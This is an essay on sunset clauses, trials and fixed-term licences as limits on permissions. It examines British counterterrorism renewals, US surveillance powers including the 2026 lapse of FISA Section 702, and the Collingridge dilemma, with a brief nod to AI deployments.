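# Sunset clauses and time-limited trials as limits on the spread of AI deployments

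## How a permission is made temporary

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a stated date unless the legislature acts to keep it. English statutes carried such clauses by 1500, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020). The American Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime, expired in March 1801 on the date set in its text. Thomas Jefferson thought every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, because no generation had the right to bind the next.

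Governments tend to set a time limit when they want to allow something that many people distrust, such as a new police power or cameras that look for suspicious behaviour in crowds. They can do the same with AI, through trials, temporary exemptions or licences that run for a few years. Whether the limit keeps the deployment from growing depends a good deal on who has to act when it expires and how hard it is for them to do so.

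### Four devices

| Device | Who decides at the end | On what evidence | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with a sunset clause | The legislature, by a new law or sometimes a resolution | Whatever legislators choose to consider, plus a review if the statute requires one | The law lapses |
| Emergency declaration that must be renewed | The executive that made it, a parliament, or both | A judgement that the emergency continues | The declaration ends, and so do the powers that depend on it |
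| Trial (a deployment permitted for a limited time or place, to learn whether it should continue) | The authority that allowed it | An evaluation, if one is ready | The permission ends |
| Licence with a fixed term | A regulator, when the holder applies | The holder's record and whatever the holder submits | That holder's permission ends |

The last column, which shows what happens if nobody decides anything, hardly varies. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that this default is the only formal difference between a temporary statute and a permanent one. The difference matters because legislatures find it hard to pass anything. During a First Congress debate over whether a revenue law should expire, Elbridge Gerry pointed out that the president or a single house could block the repeal of a law with no end date. If the law has an end date, they can let it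 lapse by doing nothing.

That advantage shrinks as renewal gets easier, so sunset clauses give opponents very different amounts of leverage. Under Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, the main powers were due to expire after 15 months, but a minister could extend them for 12 months at a time. Ireland's coronavirus law of 2020 needed a resolution of both houses to continue. Most of Scotland's coronavirus law ran for six months. The Scottish Parliament could extend it twice, by six months each time, and after 18 months only a new Act could prolong it.

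An emergency declaration adds a step, because the executive must first declare an emergency to activate powers set out in other laws. In its 2020 pandemic laws, Congress ended some provisions on a set date and made others last "during the national emergency" (Underhill and Ayres, 2022). Unless the declaration has its own expiry date, the second wording nearly reverses the default, since the provision runs until somebody ends the emergency.

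France has unusually explicit rules for trials. In a bill before the Sénat, the upper house, the government summarised the constitutional rule that local authorities may depart from the laws governing their powers as an experiment, for a limited purpose and time. Where a statute created the trial, parliament must decide before the trial ends what happens next. The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that parliament would fall short of its constitutional role if it left ministers to judge the evaluation and make the scheme permanent.

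A fixed-term licence has a named holder who wants it to continue, so a regulator can require the holder to justify renewal. Gersen compared temporary laws to venture capital, where investors fund a young company in stages and can stop at each stage. Investors can write milestones into the contract, which he thought legislators would find harder to do in a statute. A licence is closer to the investors' contract. However, some licensing rules keep the old licence in force while a renewal application is pending, so a slow regulator can prolong the permission without deciding whether to renew it.

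### Time limits as a way to learn

One argument for making permissions temporary rests on the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

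Collingridge's example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Once everybody could see the problems, changing the car meant changing many other technologies that had grown up with it. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment. It is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups gather around a technology, gain an interest in keeping it and obstruct later control. Writers on AI often invoke Collingridge's dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), for instance, connects it with the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

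*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge thought the problem could be overcome. He advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. In practice this meant small units, short lead times, low fixed costs and several technical options kept open.

A time limit on a law splits the decision into two stages. Gersen argued that two stages should lead to the right policy more often than one, because the information available some years after enactment is at least as good as what legislators had on the day. This holds only if the question has a right answer and legislators use what they have learned, and the gain is largest where the first guess is likely to be wrong. Gersen added that public alarm about a new danger often fades, and he recommended a presumption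 in favour of temporary laws for newly recognised risks.

An end date makes the legal decision easy to correct, but it doesn't stop users and suppliers from coming to depend on the technology in the meantime. Whoever lets the permission lapse then bears the consequences of stopping a system already in use. The term has to be long enough for harms to show but short enough to end before dependence sets in, and for some technologies no such term may exist. Lengthening the term has another drawback. Gersen expected people affected by a ten-year law to treat it, in its early years, much as they would a permanent one.

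Croy's objection to Collingridge also applies to trials. The ability to correct mistakes costs money, and early on nobody knows how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy concluded that the case for easy correction needs at least rough predictions of what might go wrong, which he thought were possible for many technologies. Somebody therefore has to decide at the start of a trial which harms to look for.

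People also behave differently when they know a rule will end. In Gersen's example, if a legislature suspends a tax on capital gains for a year, investors will crowd their sales into that year, so the effect looks bigger than that of a permanent cut. If a law requires a costly change for only a short period, firms may wait for it to expire. Legislators would then make the wrong decisions about which laws to renew. Gersen thought legislators learn more from temporary laws when the useful information comes from outside the law itself, such as from scientific research done during its term.

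Kysar (2011) denied that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Bar-Siman-Tov, in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, studied the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and found a significant gap between the theory of experimental lawmaking and what legislators did with temporary laws. Temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth.

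### Time limits as a way to win votes

Gersen thought politics was probably the main reason for temporary laws. A measure that opponents would block as a permanent law may pass as a temporary one, because they give up less and get another chance to stop it. Alexander Hamilton defended the American constitution's two-year limit on army funding partly because it would make the legislature vote on the army in public every two years, giving the opposition a chance to raise the alarm.

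The size of the concession depends on what everyone expects to happen when the term ends. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to its supporters, who multiply by a discount factor δ, a number below 1, for each year they have to wait. A permanent law is worth *v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* + …, which sums to *v*/(1 − δ). In the simple case in Gersen's analysis, the law runs for *n* years with no chance of renewal or repeal, and is worth a fraction 1 − δⁿ of the permanent law. With δ at 0.95 and a three-year term, the fraction is about 14 percent. If the law instead has a probability *p* of renewal at the end of each term, the fraction becomes (1 − δⁿ)/(1 − *p*δⁿ). That is about 25 percent when the chance of renewal is 50 percent, and 62 percent when it is 90 percent, so opponents who assumed the law would end could concede far more than the 14 percent they expected.

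Some evidence suggests that the bargain helps bills pass. *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) estimates from bills in the 110th US Congress that a sunset provision has an average causal effect on passage of sixty percent, and of about twenty percent among the bills that had one. Legislators may add sunsets to bills that are already in trouble, so simply comparing bills with and without them could mislead. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the number of children a legislator had as a source of variation in the choice to include a sunset. This is an odd instrument, and the estimate is valid only if family size has no other connection with a bill's success.

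An end date can make a law easier to pass, but the British peer Philip Norton warned in his foreword to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) that a promise of later review can lull legislators into taking too much on trust the first time. Supporters may also try to remove the end date as soon as the law passes. The tax cuts that the US Congress passed in 2001 were due to end in 2010, but according to *Prospect*, their Republican backers attacked the end date almost immediately. The House of Representatives later voted to make one part, the repeal of the estate tax, permanent.

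An end date supports learning only if someone makes a real decision when the term runs out, but it can make the bargain work as long as opponents believe, on the day of the vote, that there will be such a decision.

### Five outcomes

When the date arrives, a temporary permission can go one of five ways.

- Lapse: the authority ends because nobody renewed it in time. A US tax exclusion for legal services provided by employers went this way in 1992, and so, against the usual run of such laws, did some Canadian counterterrorism powers in 2007.
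- Renewal with narrower scope. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. In 2005 it renewed the scheme with a new end date and higher triggers, so that losses had to be larger before the government paid.
- Renewal unchanged. Congress has reauthorised some programmes by altering nothing except the date.
- Renewal with wider scope. A city might allow face-matching cameras at one station for a year, then renew the permission for every station.
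- Permanence: the end date disappears. Congress did this with a tax credit for low-income housing.

A temporary permission can be made permanent and widened at the same time. In 2016 France opened apprenticeships, as a trial, to people up to the age of 30. A 2018 law made the arrangement general before anyone had evaluated it, according to the impact study for the bill before the Sénat. A permission can also widen in the middle of its term, with no renewal to mark the change, so it is useful to compare what it covered at the start with what it covers now. If the temporary law is a prohibition, its expiry removes a limit instead of imposing one. Certain assault weapons became legal again under US federal law when the ban on them expired in 2004.

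Without these distinctions, a high renewal rate does not show that end dates are ineffective. A legislature ought to renew a measure that has proved useful and harmless, so if nine in ten temporary measures turned out that way, nine in ten should be renewed. Lapse rates are also hard to interpret. Bar-Siman-Tov found that most of the temporary Israeli laws in his study expired, contrary to the common assumption. This is good evidence that temporary laws often end, but weaker evidence that an end date can stop something people want to keep, because legislatures also use temporary laws as stopgaps and as answers to passing problems, and nobody needs to renew those once they have served their purpose.

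The count also depends on when someone makes it. In 1978 Congress created a system of independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials, for an initial five years. It reauthorised the system several times, last in 1994, and then let it expire. Anyone counting in 1995 would have recorded this as another sunset clause that had not ended the system it applied to.

The most telling cases are those where a measure still had supporters despite the evidence against it. Gersen describes a tax credit for employers who hired workers from targeted groups. Congress could have ended the credit by doing nothing, but extended it and made it permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on hiring.

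## Why counterterrorism powers are usually renewed

When counterterrorism powers are due to expire, the ministers and agencies that use them nearly always want to keep them. According to Blackbourn in *Accountability, Counter-Terrorism and Civil Liberties*, every British anti-terrorism law connected with the conflict in Northern Ireland in the twentieth century had a sunset clause, beginning with an Act of 1922. The clauses were meant to make Parliament review each law after the crisis and let it lapse if the country no longer needed it.

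Parliament has usually renewed counterterrorism powers, often after a very short debate, and the US Congress has done much the same. Powers that ended or shrank mostly did so because ministers no longer wanted them, a court had ruled against them or a leak had shown how officials were using them.

### A British renewal, step by step

In Britain, the home secretary can restrict suspected terrorists without a trial, for example by making them live away from their home area. A 2011 Act created these terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs). The powers were first due to expire after five years, in December 2016, but the home secretary can renew them for up to five years at a time, according to the *Explanatory Note* to a later renewal order.

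A renewal starts when the home secretary lays a draft order before Parliament. If no minister lays one, the powers lapse without a vote. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes two ways an order can become law. Under the negative procedure, it takes effect unless either house objects. Under the affirmative procedure, which applies to the TPIM powers, both houses must approve it. Neither house can amend the order, so a member who would accept the powers only for one more year, or only without forced relocation, must approve or reject the whole order.

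Legislators had little information about TPIMs when they considered the order in 2016. The government published its figures an hour and a half before the House of Commons committee met, and opposition members do not seem to have known about them, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). The committee was confused about how many measures were in force. Richard Arkless, a Scottish National Party MP, said he had expected to be told how well the measures had worked over five years, but had not been.

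Britain also has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who reports on how the laws operate. How useful the reports are depends on the reviewer. Lord Carlile, appointed in 2001, treated the need for special anti-terrorism laws as "not open to question". David Anderson, who held the post from 2011 to 2017, asked whether the powers were necessary and proportionate as well as how they operated, and published a report on the first full year of TPIMs.

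The committee debated the order for 32 minutes. Labour's Rupa Huq opened by saying that the opposition supported it, and Arkless's party did not ask for a vote. The full House of Commons then approved the order without debate. In the House of Lords, three people discussed it for 17 minutes, so the powers were extended for five years after 49 minutes of debate in total. When Parliament was considering the original bill in 2011, an MP asked whether the five-yearly review would be more thorough than the "on-the-nod" annual renewals of the past, and the minister, James Brokenshire, replied that he expected "a considered review".

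The next renewal, the *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 (Continuation) Order 2021*, extended the powers to the end of 13 December 2026. The government has made a third continuation order to keep them in force after that. It appeared on 27 November 2026, sixteen days before the deadline. The Act allows renewal for five years at a time, so the powers could now run until December 2031.

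Legislators had figures earlier this time, because the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026), with data on how the authorities used their powers during 2025, came out six weeks before the order. But the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which checks such instruments, paid the draft order little attention. Its *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) has an information paragraph on the order but does not list it among the instruments that deserve the House's special attention.

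### The British record since 1974

Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after pub bombings in Guildford and Birmingham. The Act let the government ban organisations and exclude suspects from Great Britain, and it let police hold suspects for seven days before charging them. It was due to expire after six months, but Parliament renewed it, then replaced it with new temporary versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the powers permanent.

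The power to ban organisations, which Parliament no longer has to renew, shows how much the use of a measure can change in that time. In 1974 its target was the Irish Republican Army. In 2025 police in Great Britain made 3,034 arrests for terrorism-related activity, up from 250 the year before. The Home Office linked 2,779 of the 2025 arrests to support for Palestine Action, a protest group that the government had banned in July.

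Later temporary powers are easier to trace through Parliament. The first in the table below dates from 2001 and allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Control orders, which replaced it in 2005, restricted suspects' daily lives and needed renewal every year. Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (TPIMs) replaced control orders in 2011.

| Year | Powers | Where | Debate or vote |
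|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Indefinite detention | Lords | Four speakers, one of them the minister |
| 2006 | Control orders | Commons | 13 MPs present |
| 2009 | Control orders | Lords | Attempt to reject the order failed, 135 to 48 |
| 2010 | Control orders | Lords | Attempt to reject the order failed, 57 to 49 |
| 2016 | TPIMs | Commons committee | 32 minutes, no vote |
| 2016 | TPIMs | Lords | 17 minutes, three speakers |

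Parliamentary procedure often limits these debates to ninety minutes in the Commons, and members have spent much of that time complaining that it is too short. The two Lords votes were unusual, because by convention the Lords do not defeat orders of this kind. In the second, the House would have voted against control orders if five peers had changed sides. So the annual renewals did give opponents a chance to defeat control orders, and by 2010 they had come close in the Lords.

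Poor information tended to favour renewal. In the Lords in 2009, Baroness Neville-Jones complained about a "short and incomplete debate" on whether police could continue to hold suspects for up to 28 days before charge. She said she knew too little about the current threat to feel able to support "a change". By "a change" she meant letting the longer period end, which would happen by law unless Parliament acted. After a few years of renewals, she at least saw the existing power as needing no justification.

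Court rulings have sometimes led to the end of powers when renewal debates did not. Parliament had already renewed the power to detain foreign suspects indefinitely when the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that such detention breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Control orders then replaced it. Parliament repealed a controversial power to stop and search people only after the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against it. Even a repeal could change little. Blackbourn describes the TPIMs that immediately replaced control orders as only slightly less stringent.

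TPIMs also show how a power can widen before its end date. When they were introduced, the home secretary lost the power to set a curfew or move a suspect to another area. Ministers cited this loss as a main reason for replacing annual renewal with a five-year term. The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 restored the power to relocate suspects but kept the five-year term. The act also let ministers temporarily bar some British citizens from returning home, and it had no sunset clause.

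### A power that ministers gave up

The 28-day limit that troubled Neville-Jones did end. The Terrorism Act 2006 had introduced it, and it would fall back to 14 days unless Parliament renewed it each year. The coalition government that took office in 2010 promised to reverse what it called the "substantial erosion of civil liberties". That July, Theresa May, the home secretary, told MPs that she preferred 14 days, but asked them to renew the longer limit for six months while her department reviewed counterterrorism law. In January 2011 she did not seek another renewal, and the limit fell to 14 days.

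The sunset clause made this easy because May did not need a bill to shorten the period, and no MP had to vote for releasing suspects sooner. The timing also helped, as international terrorism had killed only one person in Britain since the London bombings of 2005, and he was one of the attackers at Glasgow airport. The government also published a draft bill that could restore the 28-day limit in an emergency, so ministers had an answer if critics accused them of leaving the police short of powers.

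Still, the minister made this decision without being forced to by Parliament, and a home secretary who wanted to keep 28 days would probably have got another renewal. The new limit was also twice the seven days allowed by the 1974 Act, which had itself been an emergency measure.

### Renewals in the United States and Australia

In the United States, Congress renews a power by passing a new Act, which members can amend and the president can veto. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. Congress extended them by a few weeks, then made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006.

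Congress postponed the expiry of the other two to 2009. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, section 215, allowed the Federal Bureau of Investigation to obtain business records with the approval of a secret court. Congress extended both four more times between December 2009 and May 2011, the last time until 1 June 2015.

During those years the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents about it to journalists. Congress took another two years to change the law. In November 2014 a bill to end bulk collection fell two votes short of the sixty it needed in the Senate. The following May, the Senate's leaders wanted to extend section 215 unchanged but could not find the votes, and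 it lapsed on 1 June 2015.

In *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, Lauenroth (2025) writes that Congress let section 215 expire after a robust public debate. But the lapse lasted only about a day. On 2 June the USA FREEDOM Act revived section 215 in narrower form until December 2019. The Act banned bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request those connected with a specific term, such as a phone number. The Act also provided for outside lawyers to argue before the secret court in important cases.

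It is hard to say how much the end date contributed to this. A federal appeals court had ruled in May 2015 that section 215 did not authorise bulk collection, and an election had changed the membership of the Senate since the failed vote. The end date did put pressure on supporters of the programme, because Congress's failure to pass a bill in time stopped bulk collection in June 2015, whereas collection had continued after the failed vote in 2014. But section 215 had had an end date since 2001, and the earlier renewals had not exposed or restrained the programme. Without Snowden's disclosures, Congress might well have extended section 215 again in 2015.

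Australia has mostly postponed the expiry of its counterterrorism powers. In 2005 New South Wales created preventative detention orders, which allow police to hold a person without charge to prevent an attack. In May 2024, AustLII's text of the *Terrorism (Police Powers) Act 2002* gave the end date as 16 December 2026, 21 years after the power began. The clause is strict because it ends any order still in force that day as well as the power to make new ones. The federal parliament set its own detention orders in 2005 to expire after ten years, and has also extended them several times.

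### Who gets the blame

A legislator who votes to renew a counterterrorism power takes little personal risk. Few people will notice the vote if there is no attack, and if there is one, the legislator at least tried to prevent it. Letting the power lapse is much riskier, because after an attack opponents and journalists will ask whether the power could have stopped it. If no attack comes, the only people the legislator can point to as having benefited are a small number of suspects whom most voters dislike.

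This blame does not depend much on whether the power works. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an attack in the next year, and that the power would stop one attack in fifty. The chance that a lapse leads to an attack the power would have stopped is 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 percent. The chance that an attack follows the lapse and somebody blames the legislator is close to 50 percent. If the power would stop one attack in five, the first figure rises to 10 percent and the second hardly changes. This may be part of the reason so few people at the renewal debates pressed for evidence of effectiveness, since it would hardly have changed their own risk of blame.

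The asymmetry is strongest when people expect an attack. In October 2026 the official threat level in Britain was "severe", which means an attack is highly likely within six months. A member of Parliament who wanted the TPIM powers to lapse that December would have had to accept that an attack might well follow by spring.

Secrecy makes renewal harder to resist. The Home Office warns that too much detail about its methods could help terrorists avoid detection, which is a reasonable concern. But secrecy also leaves ministers knowing much more than the legislators who are supposed to question them. A legislator who doubts the value of a power must then risk their career on incomplete information to oppose it.

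Fear of blame does not explain every outcome, since Britain let 28-day detention lapse in 2011 and Canada let some of its powers lapse in 2007. British ministers had taken responsibility for the decision, the threat seemed to be falling, and a replacement was ready. An opposition member who votes against renewal has none of these protections. When the main parties all support renewal, as they did in 2016, nobody gains from voting against it either.

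### Do end dates make things worse?

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunset clauses entrench the powers they are supposed to limit. In her account, the promise of a later review makes cautious legislators more willing to pass an excessive law, but the review rarely corrects it. Supporters of sunsets assume that the sense of crisis will have passed by the end date, which is often wrong, and they overlook how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy. She therefore advises people worried about civil liberties not to rely on sunsets.

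The first part fits most of the British record. Ministers decided whether there would be a renewal vote, what legislators knew and what was in the order. The 28-day limit is the clearest case where the crisis had eased by the time of the review, and the power shrank, though even then the executive led the reduction. The mood reversed after Islamic State rose in 2014, and the power to relocate suspects returned in 2015.

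The second part is harder to test, because it requires knowing what would have passed without an end date. Fagan and Bilgel's estimate that sunsets help bills through Congress supports Berman in general. But Congress showed little hesitation in September 2001. Three days after the attacks, it authorised the president to use military force against those responsible, with no end date and only one vote against in the House of Representatives. If so broad a power could pass so easily, the surveillance powers of the following month may not have needed a sunset clause either. Lauenroth similarly objects that critics see end dates and excessive laws together and assume that the first caused the second. Berman's point seems stronger for measures that meet real resistance, where a few hesitant votes can decide the result.

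Lauenroth's own argument for end dates, like Elbridge Gerry's before it, is based on the presidential veto. Congress normally needs two thirds of both houses to repeal a power that the president wants to keep, but half of the House of Representatives can stop a renewal. So can 41 of the 100 senators, because it takes 60 votes to end a filibuster, which delays a bill by prolonging debate. Congress can also attach conditions to the renewal, and a president who vetoes the bill loses the power altogether.

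Lauenroth's main evidence is Congress's authorisations of military force. Congress thought it had limited the 2001 authorisation to the people and groups behind the September 11 attacks, and had rejected broader wording from President George W. Bush. Presidents have since invoked it nearly forty times, including for operations in Niger, Somalia and Yemen. A second authorisation, for the war in Iraq, also had no end date. In 2020 the Senate (55 to 45) and the House (227 to 186) voted to stop the president from using force against Iran without their approval, but he vetoed the measure. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the Iraq authorisation, but the Senate did not vote. Lauenroth points out that if the authorisation had had an end date, the same 268 votes could have ended it by blocking its renewal.

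This assumes that members would have voted the same way if their votes had settled the matter. Voting for a repeal is easier when the Senate or the president will probably block it. Lauenroth acknowledges a similar problem with the 2001 authorisation, which also covered the war in Afghanistan. He writes that letting it expire might have been politically disastrous and that the pressure to renew it would have been overwhelming. If so, opponents could not credibly threaten to let it lapse, but they could hope for a narrower version.

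That is roughly what happened to section 215 in 2015. Section 702, a power to collect the communications of foreigners overseas, also gained some privacy protections in a renewal. In both cases, a disclosure came first and members could amend the bill. Lauenroth accepts that leaks, internal investigations and reports of abuse started the best-known debates, but argues that the approaching end date made people take them more seriously.

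He also expects an end date to encourage restraint, since officials who must ask for a power again have reason to interpret it narrowly and be open about its use. The history of section 215 counts against this, because officials interpreted it very broadly and kept that interpretation secret through several renewals. An end date might still deter misuse that is likely to become public, but officials who expect it to stay secret have less reason to worry about the next vote.

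British renewals offer even less of what Lauenroth hopes for, because members cannot amend the order. They must either accept the whole power unchanged or let it lapse and risk the blame. A statute could avoid this by requiring a new Act for each renewal, or a separate vote on each part of a power. Ministers would then have to spend more time in Parliament to keep their powers.

### What repeated renewal adds up to

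A power that is likely to be renewed at each date may still lapse eventually. If each renewal passes with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of surviving five renewals is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. About two powers in five would have lapsed by then.

Parliament renewed control orders at all six annual votes from 2006 to 2011. A power with a 0.9 probability of renewal at each vote would survive six votes 53 percent of the time, so this record does not show that renewal was automatic. The record would also fit a probability of 0.99, and six votes are too few to distinguish between the two.

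In this calculation, a power's chance of lasting beyond fifteen years depends heavily on the length of the term. With annual renewal, it has to survive fifteen votes, and its chance is 21 percent. With a five-year term, it has to survive three, and its chance is 73 percent. TPIMs have now passed three such votes. By moving from annual to five-year renewal, Parliament gave up most of its chances to end the powers. The 2016 debate was also shorter than the annual debates had usually been, even though votes were now less frequent.

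Real votes are not independent, since the same parties often respond to the same threat with the same arguments. Powers also differ in their chance of renewal. If half were certain of renewal every time and the other half had a chance of 0.8 at each vote, the average at the first vote would still be 0.9. After five renewals, though, three quarters of the remaining powers would be ones that always pass, and the average chance of renewal at the next vote would be 0.95. The average would rise because weaker powers had lapsed, not because any power had become more entrenched.

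Famous cases call for caution, because they tend to be powers that lasted long enough to become famous. Bar-Siman-Tov's Israeli study covers temporary laws in general, and most of them expired. He suggests that temporary legislation may be a useful way to end policies after all. This is compatible with the British and American record of renewal, because most temporary laws can expire even if most of those that somebody wants to keep are renewed. For example, if nobody tries to renew 60 of 100 temporary laws, and each of the other 40 has a 90 percent chance of renewal, then on average 64 will expire at the first end date and 36 will be renewed.

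## What happens when an expiry date passes

When a law expires, much of the activity it has already authorised may continue, because legislators often add a savings clause that allows it. American intelligence agencies have relied on one since June 2026, when Congress failed to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 lets the agencies collect the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each person. It also makes American phone and internet companies help. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community.

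If an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can then search the stored messages for Americans' communications without a warrant, and most of the arguments in Congress are about these searches. The FBI counted 119,383 of them in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, doubted such figures in a June 2026 debate in the Congressional Record (2026). He alleged that the FBI had built a system that got around the rules and had no idea how many searches it ran.

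Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an end date, and then moved the date six times.

| When Congress acted | What it did | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Created the power | End of 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it unchanged | End of 2017 |
| January 2018 | Renewed it after a short extension, with a court-order rule for a small class of FBI searches | End of 2023 |
| December 2023 | Extended it in the annual defence bill | 19 April 2024 |
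| April 2024 | Renewed it with tighter rules for FBI searches, but made more kinds of company help | 20 April 2026 |
| April 2026 | Extended it by ten days | 30 April 2026 |
| April 2026 | Extended it again | 12 June 2026 |

(The short extension before the 2018 renewal is not counted separately.) The 2024 renewal narrowed the power in one respect and widened it in another. A proposal to add a warrant requirement for searches about Americans failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie.

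### How the 2026 renewal failed

President Trump wanted to extend the FISA surveillance power for 18 months without changes. Members of his party blocked that in the House, according to Al Jazeera's *US Congress extends controversial surveillance power under FISA for 10 days*, and on 17 April the House agreed to a ten-day extension instead.

Later that month the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement. To win over conservatives, House leaders had attached a ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Senate majority leader had already said the ban was "not happening", according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). The Senate rejected the bill, and Congress then passed the extension to 12 June.

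In return for that second extension, Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme, got a deal with the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee that was supposed to guarantee the release of a secret court opinion on Section 702 within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The committee's leaders wrote to the administration to ask for the release. The court's order was still secret in December.

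By early June the two parties seemed close to a three-year renewal with moderate reforms. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported Section 702 for years said they would not renew it while Pulte was the president's choice. *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026) reported that seven Senate Republicans also voted to block debate on the bipartisan deal.

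In a last attempt, House Republicans brought a bill to move the end date to 2 July, using a fast procedure that needs two thirds of the votes. On 11 June the bill failed by 198 votes to 218, which was 80 votes short of two thirds and also short of a simple majority. Nineteen Republicans opposed it and seven Democrats supported it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for LEGISLATIVE DAY OF JUNE 11, 2026* (2026). Both chambers then left town, and Section 702 lapsed at the end of the next day.

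A surveillance power with many supporters in both parties lapsed largely because of an argument over Pulte's appointment. The end date gave Democrats a way to object to him that they would not have had under a permanent law. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had negotiated several renewals and wanted this one, but he spoke against the extension.

### Why collection continued

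The lapse did not stop collection, because the agencies work under yearly court approvals that can outlast the statute. The process runs as follows.

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification. It sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they collect.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. It last did so on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a briefing from a policy institute that favours a warrant requirement.
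3. The government sends directives to companies, which order them to hand over the targets' communications.
4. When the statute lapses, its savings clause keeps every existing order, authorisation and directive in force until that document's own expiry date.
5. The old rules still apply to those documents. The court can enforce a directive, and a company that obeys one keeps its protection against lawsuits.

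The last two steps come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Together they moved the practical end of the programme to 17 March 2027, 278 days after the lapse. The agencies can probably also add new targets until then, because the court approves procedures, not individual targets.

The government has some control over how long this extra period lasts. It has sought fresh approvals shortly before earlier expiry dates, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. In 2026 the court gave its approval about five weeks before the statute's original April deadline. If Congress had let the law lapse on that date, collection could still have continued for almost eleven months.

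Surveillance under Section 702 would actually stop when the certifications expire. The government would then generally need a court order for each target, with a sworn statement and probable cause to believe that the person is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly prepare some 350,000 applications, and many foreigners with useful information would not meet that standard. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to look for alternatives and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order probably could not compel companies to help in the way Section 702 does.

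### The risk that companies would refuse

Supporters of renewal thought a lapse would be dangerous despite the savings clause. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told the House that it would be "uncharted territory". He argued that companies might stop complying or go to court, and that agency staff might hesitate to use an expired power for fear of personal liability. The stored messages would remain searchable but go out of date.

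Some evidence supported this. In April 2024, hours before an earlier deadline, two major providers told the government that they would or might stop complying, the Press Herald reported. Congress renewed the law that weekend, so nobody found out whether they would have stopped. Some years earlier, another company refused a directive under Section 702, though it seems to have been objecting to an expansion of the surveillance. The court ordered it to comply, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation.

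The closest precedent is a case about Yahoo, which had refused to obey a directive under the Protect America Act of 2007, the temporary law that Section 702 replaced. The act lapsed in February 2008, and the court had to decide whether it could still enforce the directive. In April it ruled that it could, because of the savings clause, and an appeal court upheld the order against Yahoo that August. Congress later strengthened the wording of the clause.

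The Brennan Center concluded from this that a company would gain nothing by refusing. It would risk fines of at least $250,000 a day, and complying would expose it to no liability. Elizabeth Goitein of the Center said in Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that the court has 30 days to settle such a challenge. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, agreed there that the lapse was not "a horrific risk", but thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove by passing an extension.

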